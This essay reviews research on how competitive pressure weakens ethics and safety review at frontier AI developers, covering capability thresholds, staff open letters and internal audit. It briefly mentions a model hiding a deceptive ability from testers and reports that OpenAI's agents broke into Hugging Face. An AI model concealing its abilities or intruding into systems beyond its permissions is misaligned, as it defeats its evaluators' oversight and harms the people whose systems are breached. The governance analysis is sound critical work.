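In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) argues that competition weakens ethics and safety review in the same way. He compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using company policies, public statements, academic work and press reports. For each company, he looked for evidence of its ethics structures, their authority over decisions, the competitive pressure on the company, employees' ability to escalate concerns, and what happened to the reviewers' influence.

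He uses "ethics suppression" to mean ethical oversight that formally exists but has little effect on decisions. Unlike ethics washing, which depends on a company's motives, suppression can happen in a company that means well. Suppose a developer sincerely sets up a safety committee and gives it six weeks to assess each model. A rival then releases a better model, and the developer cuts the review to one week. The committee still meets and nobody has deceived the public, but its members now learn too little to justify a delay.

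This is close to decoupling. Frimpong mainly adds that reviewers' influence can rise and fall with competition, so the best time to judge a review process is just after a rival has pulled ahead. He proposes minimum testing periods, among other measures, to protect reviewers at such times.

He reports the same pattern at all four companies, but his evidence can't show that competition caused it. He acknowledges that he used only public documents, coded them alone and interviewed nobody. He also chose companies that faced strong competition and had already had public disputes, so he had no calmer company to compare them with.

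Frimpong found conflict "less visible" at Microsoft, yet he treats the company as a sign that even mature review structures are at risk. His theory is hard to test if both open conflict and its absence support it. He also leaves out the recording in which a Microsoft executive blamed pressure to ship OpenAI's models for the break-up of an ethics team. That recording would have helped his argument more than anything he cites about the company.

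### Measurable thresholds

An ethics engineer who finds a gap between two groups of users may have no agreed limit to cite. Frontier developers set their limits in advance, so a safety reviewer whose tests show that a model has reached one doesn't have to persuade colleagues that the result matters. This is a considerable advantage, and the interview studies suggest that many ethics staff would like it.

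Capability thresholds and tests constrain a company less than they appear to, because the company can rewrite the thresholds and the tests are imperfect. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) explains how test results can mislead. A developer may not test for a particular ability, or a model may behave differently outside the laboratory. The people who test a model during training are often those who built it and want to release it. Most tests also show what a model does but not why, so a model capable of deception might hide an ability.

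Once a model crosses a threshold, the dispute is over whether its safeguards are adequate, which can be as hard to settle as whether a product is fair. Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, points out that a pause would be extremely costly, so everyone involved has a strong incentive to judge the safeguards adequate.

People can also disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, even after an incident. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, several outside experts thought the company's "critical" level might have been reached. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI had promised to pause development at that level until it had better controls, but by the end of the month it had not confirmed whether the level applied.

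### Researchers who can leave

Few people know how to test or control the most capable models, so a developer that ignores its safety researchers may lose them to a competitor. Jan Leike, for example, joined Anthropic after he resigned from OpenAI.

Threatening to leave helps a reviewer mainly while she stays. Once she leaves, she can't object to the next launch, and the company may close her team, as OpenAI did with its Superalignment team when the team's leaders left. The staff with the strongest doubts are likely to leave first, so the company hears fewer objections. If they join a rival and help it build better products, they may also increase the competition that caused the problem.

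Reviewers who are paid partly in shares have a further reason not to recommend a delay. Suppose a reviewer owns $4 million of her company's shares and expects a delayed launch to lower their price by 5%. The delay would cost her $200,000. Even if she is honest, she may interpret an ambiguous test result in favor of launching.

Owning shares could also make a safety reviewer more careful, since she would lose money if a disaster ruined the company. If the shares make her wealthy, she can also better afford to resign. But they lose value only when investors expect the company to suffer, so they give her no financial reason to prevent harm that would fall only on other people.

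### Companies founded on safety

OpenAI and Anthropic both started with the stated aim of making advanced AI safe and beneficial. An employee who raises a catastrophic risk at either company is more likely to be understood than an ethics owner who raises a concern at an advertising company.

There is little direct research on these employees, but some of it supports this view. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) interviewed researchers at universities and frontier developers about AI systems that might take over AI research. All those from frontier developers said their colleagues regularly discussed this possibility. One was impressed that company leaders raised worries about it themselves and encouraged staff to think about them. However, interviewees from these companies also described enormous commercial incentives and a focus on developing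 new capabilities quickly. The companies' openness about the danger is therefore weak evidence that they would accept a delay.

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied the wider community from which many safety staff come, including its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. In their view, these activities reinforce one another and link people's moral convictions to their claims about what AI will do. Members then take the shared ideas into technology companies, universities and policy organisations.

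A reviewer and an executive who both belong to this community can understand each other quickly, but they may also overlook the same dangers. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) takes the study as a warning about intellectual monoculture and about relying on trust and reputation. A team recruited largely through these forums might, for instance, test thoroughly for loss of control and give less thought to how a chatbot affects lonely teenagers. Ahmed and colleagues describe how the field grows and spreads its ideas, but they do not show how its members behave when a launch is due.

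A safety mission can become an argument for speed. If employees believe their company is the most careful one, they see falling behind as a safety risk. Anthropic reasoned along these lines when it dropped its general pledge to pause. The belief may be correct, but a reviewer who asks for a delay then has to answer a safety argument as well as a commercial one.

A company cannot simply install a safety culture, according to *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from past disasters to AI. A good culture makes it acceptable for a junior pilot to overrule a senior one when safety requires it, but the junior pilot still has to act. Written commitments are a poor guide to whether anyone would do so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 developers, and eight got 10% or less for risk culture. xAI got 50%, partly because it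 said it might survey employees about future developments. A few months later, former employees said xAI had no working safety team.

### Safety work that improves the product

Customers prefer a model that follows instructions and doesn't invent facts, so some safety work pays for itself. Schuett gives the example of Google's chatbot Bard, which made mistakes in a public demonstration. Shares in Google's parent company fell by 9%, cutting its market value by about $100 billion. The risk of losses like that gives product managers their own reasons to want more testing.

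Commercial incentives and safety overlap only partly. Customers will notice if an AI agent deletes the wrong files, but they probably won't notice whether the same model would help a stranger make a dangerous virus. Safeguards against that misuse may even annoy customers if they block legitimate questions about biology.

If executives fund safety research according to its commercial value, they will more readily fund work on preventing AI systems from deleting files than work on supervising systems that don't exist yet. A developer could then have a large and growing safety staff while neglecting the worst dangers, so headcount would be a misleading measure of its caution. In other cases, safety and performance conflict directly, as in the dispute inside OpenAI over model designs that are harder to monitor.

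### Staff letters

Employees who fail to persuade their managers individually sometimes make a joint public appeal. In June 2024, 13 people, most of them current or former OpenAI employees, published a letter asking for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* reports their claim that AI companies had retaliated against people who spoke out. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly cover illegal conduct, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. They wanted companies to stop enforcing agreements that barred criticism over risks, and to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts.

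California has since required large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, and Anthropic has promised not to use such agreements to silence safety concerns. The letter may have contributed to these changes, though others also campaigned for them. It did not secure a general right to talk to independent experts, as OpenAI's later dispute with its three researchers showed.

A much larger letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. A copy of the signatory list made that day shows 1,134 people, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta (akrolsmir, 2026). About a tenth of Anthropic's staff had signed, going by its headcount two months later. Nearly a quarter of the signatories were anonymous, but some of the industry's most senior people signed under their own names,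 including Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen.

The letter's signatories warned that using AI systems to do AI research might speed up development until people could no longer understand or control the results. According to the text in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for slowing down. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not call for a pause and disagreed among themselves on other matters.

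The letter is strong evidence that rivals' speed affects safety decisions, because people who make those decisions said so publicly. It is weaker evidence of employees' power over their employers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. The letter also didn't require any company to do anything, whereas the Google employees who protested against Project Maven in 2018 succeeded in a harder demand, that Google end a particular contract.

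The request also left it unclear who should act first. The signatories turned to the government because no company could safely slow down by itself. That September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to work together to slow development (New York State Assembly, 2026).

People who agreed on the general danger still clashed over particular decisions. Jasmine Wang signed the letter, as did Chen and Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety. OpenAI dismissed Wang about two months later. There is no sign that it did so because she signed, but signing evidently gave her little protection.

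Another letter from 2026 made a more specific demand. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes how nearly a thousand people urged the two companies to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI use. Google still made an agreement with the Pentagon that April. Employees' letters seem to work best when the signatories are hard to replace and ask for something their own company can do without giving up too much.

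### Three lines and an internal auditor

Reviewers would depend less on letters if their companies were organised differently. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) adapts an arrangement common in banking. At a frontier developer, the first line is the research and product teams, which take the risks and are responsible for managing them. The second line, which includes risk managers and compliance staff, helps the first and challenges its work. The third line, internal audit, checks the other two and reports directly to the board.

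Suppose a new model is unusually good at biology. The researchers who trained it run tests and add safeguards. A risk manager asks why they didn't test it with a skilled biologist, and has them run that test. An auditor later checks whether the risk manager saw all the results and whether anyone overruled her.

This division addresses the problem of people judging their own work. It also makes it harder for each team to assume that another is dealing with a danger, as teams can when safety is everyone's job. OpenAI's decision to put research and safety under one vice-president conflicts with this division.

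The first two lines still belong to management, so a chief executive who wants a quick launch can move or overrule the second line. Its staff may also see only what the first line chooses to show them. Critics add that no one is really in charge when several people share responsibility. Appointing a risk officer at banks may similarly have made traders less careful.

The three lines model is popular, but there is little evidence that it works. In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88% said their organisation used it. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. There is slightly more evidence for internal audit alone. In a survey of 37 audit heads at German multinationals, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of units that had not been audited, though their perceptions may not reflect an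 actual fall in risk.

Schuett's later article focuses on the auditor, because directors work part-time and depend on what executives tell them. If a chief risk officer reports that a model is safe, the auditor can tell the board that the method behind the report was flawed. The auditor can attend meetings, interview employees and read internal documents to find out whether staff follow the safety framework or treat it as a formality. An engineer who fears dismissal could take her concern to the auditor without sending confidential information outside the company.

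When Schuett wrote, no frontier developer seemed to have an internal audit team. The EU's Code of Practice now requires signatories to make someone responsible for assurance to the board, and Gomez and colleagues examine how internal audit could provide that assurance. Audits of a model's abilities give the most direct information about danger, but they are expensive and soon out of date. Audits of governance, which check who can stop a release or override a reviewer, cost less and stay valid for longer. If major models appear about every 110 days, a yearly audit could miss several launches.

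Internal audit has weaknesses too. Senior managers often find informal ways to influence it, few people understand both auditing and advanced AI, and companies may press auditors to hurry.

Even a perfect auditor would solve only the problem of bad information. As with a legally required review, the directors may learn the truth and the company may still be better off launching, because an audit doesn't make it pay for harm to others. An auditor also can't stop a rival from launching first. An audit report could have more effect at OpenAI if its directors follow the 2025 condition that they disregard shareholders' financial interests when making safety decisions.
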